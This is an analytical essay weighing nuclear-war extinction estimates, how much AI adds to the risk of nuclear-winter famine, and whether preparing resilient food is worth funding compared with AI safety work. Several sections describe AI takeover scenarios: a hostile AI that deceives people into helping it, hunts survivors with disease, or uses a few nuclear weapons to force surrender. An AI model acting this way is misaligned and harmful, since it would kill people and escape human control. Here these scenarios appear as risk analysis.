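The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear War, Nuclear Winter, and Human Extinction* is more pessimistic, predicting that a nuclear winter would kill most humans and large animals in a mass extinction. Even this prediction allows for some survivors, so it is compatible with recovery. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, concludes that nuclear war is a global catastrophic risk but not an existential one.

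### From 1 in 16,000 to 1 in 170 billion

Numerical estimates differ enormously. The philosopher Toby Ord gave his in *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk. The forecasting tournament that Karger describes asked for the chance that nuclear war would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people. Its superforecasters had a strong record of predicting world events. Vasco Grilo, a researcher then contracting for ALLFED, made the lowest estimate, in *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*.

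| Estimate | Outcome | Period | Average yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament's existential risk experts | fewer than 5,000 survivors | 2023–2050 | 1 in 16,000 |
| Tournament's nuclear experts | fewer than 5,000 survivors | 2023–2050 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Ord | existential catastrophe | 2021–2120 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Tournament's superforecasters | fewer than 5,000 survivors | 2023–2050 | 1 in 280,000 |
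| Grilo | extinction | 2025–2050 | 1 in 170 billion |

Ord's figure isn't strictly comparable with the others, because it includes collapse without recovery.

Grilo's calculation starts with three factors:

1. The chance that someone uses a nuclear weapon in war is 1.31% a year. This comes from a forecast on the website Metaculus of 29% before 2050.
2. If that happens, the chance that the world can't produce enough food is 4.22%. This comes from a million simulated wars with different numbers of warheads, targets and amounts of soot.
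3. If the world can't produce enough food, the chance that everyone dies is one in a million.

Multiplying them gives 5.53 × 10^-10 a year. Grilo then combines this with a second estimate, 6.36 × 10^-14, based on how many people past wars killed. The method is a geometric mean, the square root of the product:

*√(5.53 × 10^-10 × 6.36 × 10^-14) ≈ 5.93 × 10^-12*

Grilo's answer depends heavily on the use of a geometric mean, which gives a very low estimate a lot of influence. An ordinary average of the two estimates would be about 2.8 × 10^-10, or 47 times higher. If the figure from past wars were 10,000 times lower, the geometric mean would fall a hundredfold, while the ordinary average would barely change. No past war blocked sunlight across the world, so the historical figure deserves less influence than the geometric mean gives it.

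The food factor matters less. Grilo assumes that people share food equally, eat all the edible animal feed and waste nothing at home, so shortages begin only at about 84 Tg of soot. Without international trade, they would begin at about 10 Tg. But even if every nuclear war caused a global shortage, the product of the three factors would be only 24 times higher.

Most of the disagreement is about the third factor, the chance that a global food shortage leads to extinction. Combined with Grilo's first two factors, the superforecasters' estimate implies a chance of 0.6%, and the nuclear experts' estimate implies nearly 8%. Grilo chose 0.0001% because a typical mammal species lasts about a million years.

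A commenter on Grilo's essay objects that one in a million is the chance of extinction in an ordinary year, so if the chance is the same during a global food shortage, the shortage adds no danger. Grilo replies that people are so much safer than other mammals that only a food shortage would put them in the position of a typical species. That is a reason to think the number is low, but it doesn't justify one in a million specifically. Luke Oman, a climate scientist who has worked on nuclear winter, guessed between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 for a 150 Tg war, which is more severe than Grilo's threshold.

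Another commenter thinks that any estimate so small must underestimate the chance that the model is wrong. Suppose we are 90% sure that the yearly risk is practically zero, but think there is a 10% chance that it is at least 1 in 100,000. The average is then at least one in a million, about 170,000 times Grilo's estimate. Grilo answers that the model would have to miss 99.9998% of the risk for the superforecasters to be right. The commenter doesn't find this surprising. If a program meant to print random digits prints 200 zeros in a row, the cause is almost certainly a bug, so a model that assumes the program works would miss nearly all the probability of that output.

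The commenter is right that Grilo's figure shows what follows from certain assumptions and that we shouldn't use it as betting odds. But Grilo's broader claim, that nuclear war is unlikely to kill everyone directly, has wide support. Ladish, in *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, puts the chance below 1% even for a full-scale exchange. Carl Shulman, who researches long-term risks, puts the chance that nuclear weapons directly cause extinction by 2100 well below 0.1%.

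These judgements assume arsenals of roughly today's size. In *Comment on "Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction"*, Shulman (2020) calculates that the United States and China could each build more than 20,000 intercontinental missiles if they spent as much of their income on weapons as the superpowers did in the 1950s. With several warheads on each missile, there could be millions of warheads within about a decade. AI and robotics could raise the number further by making economies much larger.

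### Indirect damage to the future

Shulman agrees with Grilo about direct extinction but thinks most of the existential risk from nuclear war is indirect. A war that wrecked Russia and the NATO countries could end international cooperation and weaken liberal democracy. It could also release secret stocks of biological weapons while destroying the defences against them.

In his main example, the war destroys the NATO economies and their chip supply, and China dominates the world just as very powerful AI arrives. One dictator's values could then shape the future permanently. This could happen without any nuclear winter.

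Grilo accepts that these effects matter but doubts they are large, and would not be surprised if the chance of nuclear war leading to a permanent AI dictatorship were below 1 in 100 million this century. Shulman does not think the danger is remote. Neither has much evidence, because researchers have rarely studied how likely such a dictatorship is to become permanent. A huge war could also change history for the better, for example by frightening governments into cooperation, though it would be reckless to count on that.

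Denkenberger and colleagues (2022) estimated that a full-scale nuclear war would reduce the value of the long-term future by 24% in one model and 7% in another. These aren't probabilities of extinction, because such figures can include much milder changes, such as slightly worse values built permanently into AI, as a comment on *Nuclear weapons problem profile* explains.

If Shulman is right, preventing nuclear war matters greatly for the long-term future, but food may not, because it can't rebuild Washington or bring back a democratic government. Shulman says his argument applies less to protecting countries outside the war, and Grilo adds that poor countries have little influence over powerful technologies.

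However, famine could reach powerful countries that took no part in the war, such as Russia and China in the 27 Tg scenario of a war between India and Pakistan. Starving states with nuclear weapons might threaten their neighbours to get grain, or their governments might be replaced by leaders who would. Resilient food could help prevent a second war, which is probably its most plausible effect on the long-term future. Nobody has estimated how large that effect would be.

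### Could a war delay dangerous AI?

A nuclear war might also reduce the existential risk from advanced AI by destroying the chip factories, data centres and power stations needed to build it. A long delay would give researchers more time to make AI safe.

A war that destroyed the main centres of chip production would probably delay AI development somewhat. But the knowledge would survive, and people could copy existing models from any undamaged data centre. A country that stayed out of the fighting might lose little and take the lead, as China does in Shulman's example.

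Delay also helps only if people use the time well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that advanced AI has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it arrives on schedule. Fifteen extra years of careful research might lower that risk to 7%. If the surviving powers distrusted one another and rushed to rebuild their armies with AI, the risk might rise to 13%. A war that people blamed on AI could lead to strict controls or to a new arms race.

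The possible benefit is therefore speculative, whereas a large nuclear war would kill many people. That benefit is also a poor argument against preparing food. Feeding people might help industry recover and bring advanced AI back slightly sooner, but it might also leave more stable governments in charge of the AI.

### A hostile AI that survives the war

The RAND team concluded that an AI would need four things to exterminate humanity: the aim of doing so, control over key physical systems, the ability to deceive people into helping it, and the ability to keep operating without people. Today's AI lacks the last, because it depends on power stations and data centres that people maintain. An AI that started an all-out nuclear war would probably destroy what it needs to keep running.

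The war would be more dangerous if the AI had robots to maintain its equipment, because it could then hunt for survivors or release diseases. The fates of the groups in the earlier example would no longer be independent, since the same enemy would be looking for all of them. Shulman expects nuclear weapons to contribute to extinction mainly in this way, in combination with biological weapons and AI.

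A hostile AI may not need to kill many people to take control. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation, argues in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that an AI could take control first and exterminate people later, at any speed. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people and led the Netherlands, a country of nine million, to surrender. The comparison is limited because Germany also had an army to occupy the country. But if an AI used a few nuclear weapons to force a surrender, it could gain permanent control without causing a famine, and resilient food would then offer no protection.

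If the AI did cause a famine and kept attacking, food would give survivors more time to stop it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that survivors have a 10% chance each year of disabling the AI, and the AI has a 30% chance each year of killing the last of them. With food for only one year, their chance of winning is 10%. If they can feed themselves indefinitely, it rises to

*0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3) = 25%*

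If they have no way to disable the AI, food only postpones their deaths.

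## How much of the risk from AI runs through lost sunlight

The share of AI risk that involves lost sunlight depends on whether we count AI catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, or existential catastrophes from AI. The two shares differ greatly, because a nuclear winter could kill a tenth of humanity but the survivors would probably recover.

The two totals also contain different events, because permanent disempowerment by AI would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

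### An invented example

Suppose that the chance of a large nuclear war by mid-century is 5%, and that 30% of this risk is attributable to AI. Suppose also that such a war has a 40% chance of blocking enough sunlight to kill a tenth of humanity. The chance that AI causes a famine on this scale is

*0.05 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.006*

or 0.6%. If the chance of any AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity is 10%, lost sunlight accounts for 6% of it.

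If humanity would never recover from 2% of these famines, the existential risk through lost sunlight is 0.012%. If the total existential risk from AI is 5%, lost sunlight accounts for 0.24% of it, or about 1 part in 400. This share is so much smaller because counting only the famines without recovery cuts the famine risk to a fiftieth, while the total risk from AI only halves.

### Forecasts of nuclear war

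The 5% is close to what nuclear experts believe. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median answer was 5% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters. A sample of the public gave 10%. The middle half of the experts' answers ran from 1% to 18.5%. The experts answered in 2024, before New START expired.

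A threshold of ten million deaths includes many nuclear wars that would leave most of the world's harvests intact. The smallest war in Xia's study kills 27 million people directly but produces only 5 Tg of soot.

Estimates of the chance of severe sunlight loss also vary. Luisa Rodriguez, who studied the question for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, put the chance of a nuclear war between the United States and Russia at about 0.38% a year. She gave such a war an 11% chance of causing a severe nuclear winter, according to the 2023 essay *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*.

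Forecasters on Metaculus' *If there's a nuclear conflict involving >100 detonations* were more pessimistic. In December 2024, 26 of them gave a 60% chance that such a war would kill more than a billion people within ten years. The forecast counts deaths from the explosions and lost trade, so their estimate for lost sunlight alone should be lower.

### What forecasters think AI adds

The 30% is the hardest input to check, because nobody seems to have published a pair of forecasts for nuclear war with and without AI. The nearest substitute is a policy question in the survey by Williams and colleagues. Participants imagined that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France had agreed on a way to assess the risks of AI in nuclear command, and had suspended the use of high-risk models there. The median expert thought this would cut the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 20%, and the median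 superforecaster said 7%.

AI's total effect could well be larger, because the policy would not stop a forged video or a preventive strike on a data centre, and it leaves out four nuclear states. But some participants may have expected the talks themselves to calm relations between the five powers, which would make AI's contribution look too big. The researchers told them to count only the policy's effects, but better relations could be one of those effects.

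The same survey gives little support to the fear that AI will expose hidden nuclear forces. The median participant would not change their forecast if they learned that missile submarines had become easier to detect.

In *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, Wehsener, Walker and colleagues (2022) asked professional forecasters whether states would build neural networks into nuclear command by 2028. The forecasters gave a 20% chance for the United States and 15% for China, counting only cases that become public by 2038. One forecaster thought China was more likely than the United States to do it (70% against 60%) but much less likely to be found out. The forecasters did not estimate how much these systems would change the risk of war.

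The Metaculus question *Five years after AGI, will nuclear deterrence no longer hold?* (will_aldred, 2024) does depend on AI. In October 2025, 34 forecasters gave a 30% chance that deterrence would no longer hold five years after AGI. Deterrence can fail without a war, for example if the weaker side gives in. Forecasters on a related question gave an 8% chance of a third world war within five years of AGI.

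Even the 8% figure needs a matching forecast for the same years without AGI before it can be used to estimate how much risk AI adds. The attributable fraction for world wars would be (8 − 5) ÷ 8, or about 38%, if that forecast were 5%, and zero if it were also 8%.

### Forecasts of AI catastrophe

Forecasts of AI catastrophe differ partly because they count different things. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that, in a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would kill about 16 million times as many people as the survey's threshold of 50 deaths.

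At the other end, AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its 2023 survey of AI researchers reports a median 5% chance of human extinction or something similar, with 10% on one version of the question. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* disputes how much weight this deserves. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, says that a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers suggests they are not concerned.

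Individual estimates vary even more. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%, and that one safety researcher puts it at 99.99%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, puts it at 10% to 20%, but says that anyone who gives such a number "is really just making a wild guess".

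The 2022 tournament that Karger describes is more useful here because it defined catastrophe the same way for nuclear war and AI, as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2050 at 1.8% for nuclear war and 0.7% for AI. Specialists in each field put it at 3.4% for nuclear war and 5% for AI.

A war that killed a tenth of humanity would probably do so mostly through famine, so these nuclear figures replace the first and third inputs in the example, which multiply to 2%. They need only an attributable fraction. If the policy answers of 7% and 20% stand in for it, AI's contribution to such wars is 0.13% for superforecasters and 0.68% for specialists. Adding these to the other AI risks gives a share of

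- 0.13 ÷ (0.7 + 0.13), or about 15%, for superforecasters;
- 0.68 ÷ (5 + 0.68), or about 12%, for specialists.

Both shares are about double the 6% in the example. They are rough because they combine two surveys and assume that the forecasters' AI estimates exclude nuclear wars caused by AI. The shares would be slightly higher if the estimates included those wars, and lower if many of the deaths came from lost trade instead of lost sunlight.

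The superforecasters' share is larger, but their estimate of the total risk from AI is smaller. They think AI adds little to the danger of nuclear war, but they also think other AI catastrophes are unlikely, so the added nuclear risk is a sizeable part of their total.

Metaculus forecasts can be used to compare the risks from nuclear war and AI as catastrophes get deadlier. In September 2025, forecasters on *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (2018) gave a 35% chance of such a fall within some five-year period. The *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) contains forecasts of what would cause it. The table multiplies that 35% by the forecasts for nuclear war (October 2024) and AI (August 2025), and then by the chance that each kind of catastrophe would kill at least 95% of people.

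| | Nuclear war | AI failure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of catastrophes | 26% | 28% |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100 | 9.1% | 9.8% |
| Chance that a catastrophe kills 95% or more | 5% | 25% |
| Chance of at least 95% dying | 0.5% | 2.5% |

By these numbers, nuclear war is almost as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but only a fifth as likely to kill nearly everyone. If AI caused 30% of the nuclear risk, the resulting nuclear wars would make up 22% of AI catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity and 5% of those that kill nearly everyone. Their share of existential risk from AI should be lower still, because even a 95% loss would leave about 400 million people, who might recover.

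### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input of the example at a time. It keeps all other AI risk fixed at 9.4% for catastrophes and just under 5% for existential catastrophes, so a higher famine risk also raises the total. The ranges for the first three inputs come from the forecasts above, except the 60% for the attributable fraction, which is a guess at the figure someone who mostly blames AI would give.

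| Input | In the example | Range | Share of catastrophes | Share of existential catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a large nuclear war | 5% | 1% to 18.5% | 1.3% to 19% | 0.05% to 0.9% |
| Fraction attributable to AI | 30% | 7% to 60% | 1.5% to 11% | 0.06% to 0.5% |
| Chance of severe sunlight loss | 40% | 11% to 60% | 1.7% to 9% | 0.07% to 0.4% |
| All other AI risk | 9.4% and 5% | 25% to 1% | 2.3% to 38% | 0.05% to 1.2% |
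| Famines without recovery | 2% | 0.01% to 8% | no effect | 0.001% to 1% |

The share of AI catastrophes that involve lost sunlight depends most on the amount of other AI risk, and almost as much on the chance of nuclear war. Someone who thinks AI is otherwise fairly safe should expect lost sunlight to account for a large part of the remaining risk. Uncertainty about soot matters less, at least within this range. But if the Los Alamos team is right about how cities burn, the chance of severe sunlight loss could be far below 11%, and lost sunlight would account for almost none of the risk.

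The existential share depends far more on the chance that humanity fails to recover than on anything else. The range for that chance spans a factor of 800, from Luke Oman's higher guess for extinction after a 150 Tg war to the 8% implied by the tournament's nuclear experts. Even at 8%, the existential share stays below 1%. It would reach 6%, like the other share, only if humanity failed to recover from about half of these famines.

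Setting every input to its most favourable value at once raises the share of existential risk from AI that runs through lost sunlight to about 35%. But those values require being very pessimistic about nuclear war, soot and recovery, and very optimistic about every other danger from AI.

### A scenario model from 2023

The 2023 essay that cites Rodriguez tries to divide up all the catastrophes that AI might cause. Its writers entered it in a contest held by Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, and wanted to know how much of the risk comes from loss of control. They assumed that AGI arrives by 2070 and worked in four steps:

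1. They took the total from Metaculus. In May 2023 its forecasters gave a 38% chance that the population would fall by at least a tenth within five years by 2100, and a 46% chance that AI would be the cause. The product is 17%. Dividing by a 65% chance of AGI by 2070 gives 26%.
2. They split this risk into 16 scenarios, according to whether competition is intense, whether AI improves quickly, whether one AI system or several become dominant, and whether the AI shares its operators' aims. For example, the scenario with intense competition, fast progress, several systems and misaligned AI gets 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 9.6% of the total.
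3. In each scenario, they estimated how much of the risk comes from loss of control and how much from other causes, such as people misusing an AI that still obeys them.
4. They estimated how often humanity would fail to recover.

| | Loss of control | Other causes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 5.7% | 6.0% | 11.7% |
| Recovery | 3.3% | 10.9% | 14.3% |
| Total | 9.1% | 16.9% | 26.0% |

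The paper concluded that Open Philanthropy should pay more attention to nuclear war and pandemics made worse by AI. But the model's 16.9% combines nuclear war with engineered diseases, permanent dictatorship and the slow erosion of human values. It also leaves out some nuclear wars, because the paper counts accidental escalation by automated military systems as loss of control. A war that a misaligned AI provoked through propaganda would count as loss of control too.

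Most of the inputs are the writers' own guesses, entered as single numbers without uncertainty ranges. The writers warn that they had too little time to test the main claims, and they later told a commenter that they should have consulted at least a few researchers. Using the 2025 Metaculus figures of 35% and 28% lowers the first step from 26% to 15% and the total from 6.0% to about 3.5%.

A cross-check against Metaculus forecasts initially gave some support to the model's estimate of 11.7%. In 2023, forecasters gave a 68% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95% of people, and multiplying this by the 17% gives 12%. By September 2025 the 68% had fallen to 25%, and the same calculation gives about 2.5%, which no longer matches the model's estimate.

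Rodriguez's numbers allow a rough estimate of the missing nuclear part. A 0.38% yearly chance of war, and an 11% chance that such a war causes severe nuclear winter, imply about a 3% risk of severe nuclear winter between 2023 and 2100. If AI doubled this risk, it would add 3 percentage points, or about 12% of the model's 26%. This share is close to those from the 2022 tournament.

Nuclear winter's share of the existential risk depends on how likely we think recovery is. The writers assume in every scenario that at least 20% of catastrophes from other causes are unrecoverable. At 20%, the added nuclear winters would make up about 5% of the model's existential risk, and at the 2% in the example, about 0.5%. The 20% seems too high for a famine. The writers defend high figures partly by arguing that a disease that killed 95% of people could end industry permanently, because survivors couldn't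 reach the remaining fossil fuels without heavy machinery. Nuclear winter would probably leave many more survivors.

### Fifteen per cent in ten years

In the comments on *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one writer puts the chance of nuclear war in the next ten years at about 15%, mostly because rapid progress in AI would cause extreme tension. The writer says it is important to find ways to avoid such a war. David Denkenberger replies that another option is to become resilient to it, and the writer agrees that resilience seems very neglected.

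Fifteen per cent in ten years is about 1.6% a year, compared with about 0.24% for the experts' 5% by 2045. Part of the gap arises because the writer's definition doesn't require 10 million deaths. The rest probably comes from different expectations about AI. In a November 2026 update, the writer puts the median date for AGI at around the end of 2027 if nobody deliberately slows it down. Someone who expects AGI that soon will also expect the most dangerous years to come soon. The writer gives no calculation for the 15%, so it is little more than one informed person's opinion.

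When asked about other dangers, the writer gives a similar chance of an engineered pandemic, mostly in cases where a misaligned AI hunts down the survivors. The writer thinks a hostile AI would prefer disease to nuclear weapons because disease leaves factories and power stations that it can use. Nuclear war would more likely start between states for ordinary reasons, and the writer expects civilisation to rebuild eventually. The writer also puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at about two-thirds.

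Under these opinions, lost sunlight accounts for a small share of the risk from AI, despite the high chance of nuclear war. If "mostly" means 60%, and the other inputs stay as in the example, the risk of a famine caused by AI is 0.15 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 3.6%. That is about 5% of the writer's total risk of AI catastrophe, because the risk of extinction is so large. If 2% of the famines were unrecoverable, lost sunlight's share of the existential risk would be about 0.1%, less than half the figure in the example. Denkenberger's answer still makes sense to someone with these views, because a 3.6% chance of famine is six times the example's 0.6%.

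### AI catastrophes in normal sunlight

In the example, 94% of AI catastrophes and more than 99% of existential ones don't involve sunlight loss. The main possibilities are these:

| Route | What happens to food | Which total it belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered disease | Crops grow, but there may be too few healthy people to harvest and move them. | catastrophes, and existential ones if too few people survive |
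| Attack on power, ports and payments | Crops grow, but supplies of fuel, fertiliser and food fail. | catastrophes, if enough people starve |
| Violent AI takeover | It depends on what the AI destroys, but it has reasons to leave industry intact. | usually both |
| Gradual disempowerment | People may eat better than ever. | existential only |
| Permanent dictatorship supported by AI | The rulers decide who eats. | existential, and catastrophes if enough people die |

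Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence as companies and governments hand more decisions to AI. It can happen without an attack, and perhaps without an AI that seeks power. Competition could be enough to cause it if organizations that kept people in charge lost to those that relied on AI.

No forecast divides the remaining 94% among these routes. The routes to catastrophe in the Axios article include biological and chemical weapons, attacks on infrastructure and the centralisation of power, but not nuclear war. It mentions nuclear war only as a comparison, when the AI researcher Yann LeCun calls AI doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. The omission suggests that few people who speak of AI doom have nuclear winter in mind, though a short news article may leave out a route that its sources haven't dismissed.

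The share of existential risk that comes from lost sunlight also depends on whether the total includes disempowerment. Axios points out that some people who give odds of doom mean extinction, while others include losing control over society. Suppose that 2 percentage points of the 5% existential risk in the example come from disempowerment that most people survive. Counting only extinction and collapse would lower the total to 3% and raise the share from lost sunlight from 0.24% to 0.4%, even though the risk of famine would be the same.

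## Whether preparing food is worth the money and the side effects

Even if the loss of sunlight after a nuclear war accounts for only a small share of the danger from AI, it could be one of the cheapest parts to reduce. Whether it is depends on how much preparation costs, how much harm it prevents, and whether it makes nuclear war more likely.

### What preparation costs

Most proposed preparation consists of plans and trials, not stockpiles. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) puts the cost of planning, research and development at $26–190 million in one version of its model and $10–100 million in another. Campaigning for national plans and trade agreements is cheaper, at about $1 million per campaign according to *Resilience to Nuclear & Volcanic Winter* (Pinsent, 2024), a study for the Centre for Exploratory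 Altruism Research (CEARCH).

The table shows ALLFED's ranges for separate tasks, along with Denkenberger's estimates for a pilot plant and for storing food.

| Preparation | Cost |
|---|---|
| Planning | $1–30 million |
| Research | $10–100 million |
| Development | $10–100 million |
| One pilot plant | $1–20 million |
| Training people to produce the foods | $10–100 billion |
| Storing enough food to feed everyone for years | tens of trillions of dollars |

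Governments could leave most of the training until after a disaster, but the training would then take up some of the months before food stocks run out.

The table leaves out seed stocks and trade agreements. Enough rapeseed to plant 50 million hectares would weigh about 250,000 tonnes. At an invented price of $2,000 a tonne, it would cost $500 million, several times the research budget, and governments would have to replace the seed every few years. A trade agreement would cost little, but exporters would have to promise to sell grain when their own people might be short of it.

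### A comparison with AI safety

Denkenberger and colleagues compared resilient food with work on making AGI safe, which many people who study existential risk consider the top priority. They used a Monte Carlo model, which picks a random value from a plausible range for each uncertain input, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times.

The model has two versions. The survey version uses answers from eight of the 32 researchers ALLFED asked. Four of the eight were affiliated with ALLFED, and two had co-written the paper. The expert version uses the judgement of one author, Anders Sandberg of Oxford University. For each main input, the table gives the range that has a 90% probability in each version.

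| Input | Survey version | Expert version |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of full-scale war between Russia and the United States | 0.006–2% | 0.02–1.5% |
| Loss of humanity's long-term potential in such a war | 1–90% | 5–10% |
| Share of that loss that preparation prevents | 3–90% | 10–50% |
| Years for which preparation stays useful | 5–50 | 30–150 |

The benefit from preparing for nuclear war is roughly

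*benefit per dollar = yearly chance × years × loss × share prevented ÷ cost*

With the expert version's averages, this is 0.005 × 75 × 0.07 × 0.2 ÷ 40,000,000, or about 1.3 × 10^-10 per dollar, so a million dollars would preserve about 0.013% of humanity's long-term potential.

The model's average inputs imply a 5% to 6% existential risk from AGI. The model assumes that doubling total AI safety work would avert about 3% of these catastrophes, that about 500 researchers will work on the problem, and that one researcher's career costs $6 million. It compares spending on food with spending an extra dollar on AI safety after the field has received $3 billion.

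| Money for food | Value relative to AI safety, survey version | Confidence that food is better | Value relative to AI safety, expert version | Confidence that food is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next dollar | 400 times | 98% | 100 times | 99% |
| Average over the programme | 20 times | 92% | 10 times | 97% |
| 100 millionth dollar | 6 times | 84% | 4 times | 93% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly higher confidence for the 100 millionth dollar, at 86% and 95%. In both cases, "confidence" means how often food does better within the model, not how likely the model is to be right. Denkenberger and colleagues stress that predicting effects on the distant future is extremely uncertain.

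The next dollar is so cost-effective because the model assumes that an extra dollar's value is inversely proportional to the total already spent, which is under $1 million according to the paper. If that total includes the roughly $3 million that Open Philanthropy gave Pennsylvania State University for similar research, the next dollar is worth about a quarter as much.

The assumption that doubling AI safety work would avert 3% of AI catastrophes matters just as much. If it would avert 20%, spending on AI safety would be nearly seven times as valuable, and worth more than the 100 millionth dollar spent on food in both versions. The paper tests how sensitive its results are to the food inputs, but not to this assumption.

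The result also depends on what counts as a loss. An earlier version of the model counted only collapse without recovery, and it estimated that the 100 millionth dollar spent on resilient food was about half as valuable as a dollar spent on AI safety. The 2022 version also includes less complete damage, such as worse human values that AI then makes permanent. Other inputs changed too, but the wider definition, which is very hard to check, greatly raises the estimated value of preparing food.

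### What changes if AI causes nuclear wars

The model treats nuclear war and AI catastrophe as independent. Its nuclear estimates rely heavily on the decades that have passed without a nuclear war, so they include little of whatever risk AI is now adding.

If the expert version's average of 0.5% a year is the risk without AI, and the attributable fraction is 30%, the total risk is 0.5 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.71% a year. Preparing for nuclear war then becomes 43% more valuable.

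But AI safety work might prevent some of the extra wars. Over 75 years, they would add about 16 percentage points to the risk of war. If each war reduced humanity's potential by 7%, the expected loss would be about 1.1%, a fifth of the loss from the AI risk already in the model. If safety work reduced this danger as well as it reduced the others, it would become about 20% more valuable. Food's advantage over safety work for the 100 millionth dollar would then grow only from 4 times to about 4.8 times. Even this may overstate the value of safety work, because making AI obey its operators wouldn't stop governments from fighting over who controls it.

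Beliefs about AI make a bigger difference. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that AGI would make food preparation useful for less time, by either destroying humanity or providing better technology. If AGI arrived in ten years, the expert version's estimate of 75 useful years would fall to ten, and the 100 millionth dollar would do more good if spent on AI safety than on food preparation.

Someone who puts the existential risk from AI at two-thirds should favour AI safety even more strongly. Safety work would be about 12 times as valuable as in the model, while food would lose two-thirds of its long-term value because AI would end most of the futures it protected. For the 100 millionth dollar, the ratio of food's value to that of safety work would fall from 4 to about 0.1. The next dollar would still do nearly three times as much good if spent on food, but only if the first few million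 dollars achieve as much as the model assumes.

### What reviewers thought

Three reviewers for The Unjournal, which publishes open reviews of research, gave the journal version of *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes* overall scores of 40, 80 and 65 out of 100.

The harshest reviewer objected to comparing resilient food with AI safety, because a mediocre case for food could look excellent beside a poor case for AI safety. The reviewer thought it would have been clearer to compare food with doing nothing. The reviewer also pointed out that the expert version amounts to a survey of one person, and that the paper doesn't discount future costs or benefits, though economists usually do.

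The same reviewer called it "prima facie absurd" that about $86 million could prevent around 40% of the harm from a full-scale nuclear war. The authors replied that this figure covers only work before the disaster, but they agreed it was probably too low and said they had since raised it. This concession is serious because food loses its advantage for the last dollar in the expert version if the work costs four times as much, and in the survey version too if it costs six times as much.

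The researchers had better answers to other criticisms. Sandberg chose his inputs without seeing those of the survey version. Research can also be worthwhile before anyone has spent the full budget, because it shows which foods deserve more money. The researchers said they wanted to attract new funding for food, not take it from AI safety.

Anca Hanea, who studies decisions under uncertainty, gave the score of 80 but asked whether something might influence both risks. The authors agreed that AI in nuclear command could change the chance of war, and that a war could destroy chip factories. They left these interactions out because modelling them would have required a much longer paper. Scott Janzwood, a political scientist, warned that policymakers might mistake the 84% for a frequency measured in experiments.

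Rethink Priorities was much less optimistic about a related project, a series of increasingly large trials costing $10–100 million. Its researcher estimated that the trials would cost about $260 million for each 0.01 percentage point reduction in existential risk, making them about a hundredth as cost-effective as ALLFED estimated its own work to be. Rethink Priorities and ALLFED disagreed mainly about how much existential risk a full-scale war carries. Rethink Priorities used 0.12–2%, while the survey version uses a 1–90% loss of humanity's potential.

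The researcher still thought somebody should probably run the trials, but had spent only about 20 hours on the question and had no scientific background. Even so, the low range for existential risk fits better with the evidence that many people would survive and could rebuild.

### Judging food by the lives it saves now

If famine is very unlikely to end humanity, existential risk may be the wrong measure. In a note added to *More global warming might be good to mitigate the food shocks* in 2024, Vasco Grilo wrote that he now thought these shocks posed an astronomically low extinction risk. He therefore preferred to judge interventions by their near-term effects on welfare or economic growth.

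In *Saving lives in normal times is better to improve the longterm future*, Grilo also challenges the idea that saving lives in a catastrophe is special. He assumes that the value of saving a life rises by the same factor as the population falls, so each life saved counts double if half of humanity dies. But if such a catastrophe has only a 2% chance, preparing to save one life in it is worth 0.04 of a life saved today.

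He also assumes that saving a life costs the same in either case. That is doubtful for food, because a single research programme might help hundreds of millions of people, so saving each life could cost far less.

Preparing food can still look good by this standard. In the first worked example of the chain from AI to famine, it saved an expected 1.25 million lives. If that protection cost $100 million, each life saved would cost $80, or $2,000 in the pessimistic variant, where it saved 50,000 lives. Denkenberger and colleagues cite a range of $900 to $7,000 per life for charities assessed by GiveWell, an American charity evaluator. The estimates for food count only wars caused by AI, so including protection against other disasters would lower the cost per life. If preparation cost $1 billion, however, the pessimistic figure would rise to $20,000.

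Pinsent estimates that a $1 million advocacy campaign would prevent 6,000 deaths on average, at about $170 per death prevented. Policy experts gave a two-person, five-year effort a 25% chance of achieving a major policy breakthrough in one country. Pinsent concludes that advocacy is about 30 times as cost-effective as a typical GiveWell recommendation. A reviewer of *Resilience to nuclear and volcanic winter* lowered this to about four times, partly because the estimate had already fallen to a tenth of its original value during the review.

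New foods contribute almost nothing to that result. The reviewer calculated that a policy breakthrough improving only resilient food would prevent less than 1% as many deaths as one that also improved trade and ordinary adaptation. ALLFED replied that this understates the value of research, and that the model doesn't count relocated crops as resilient food.

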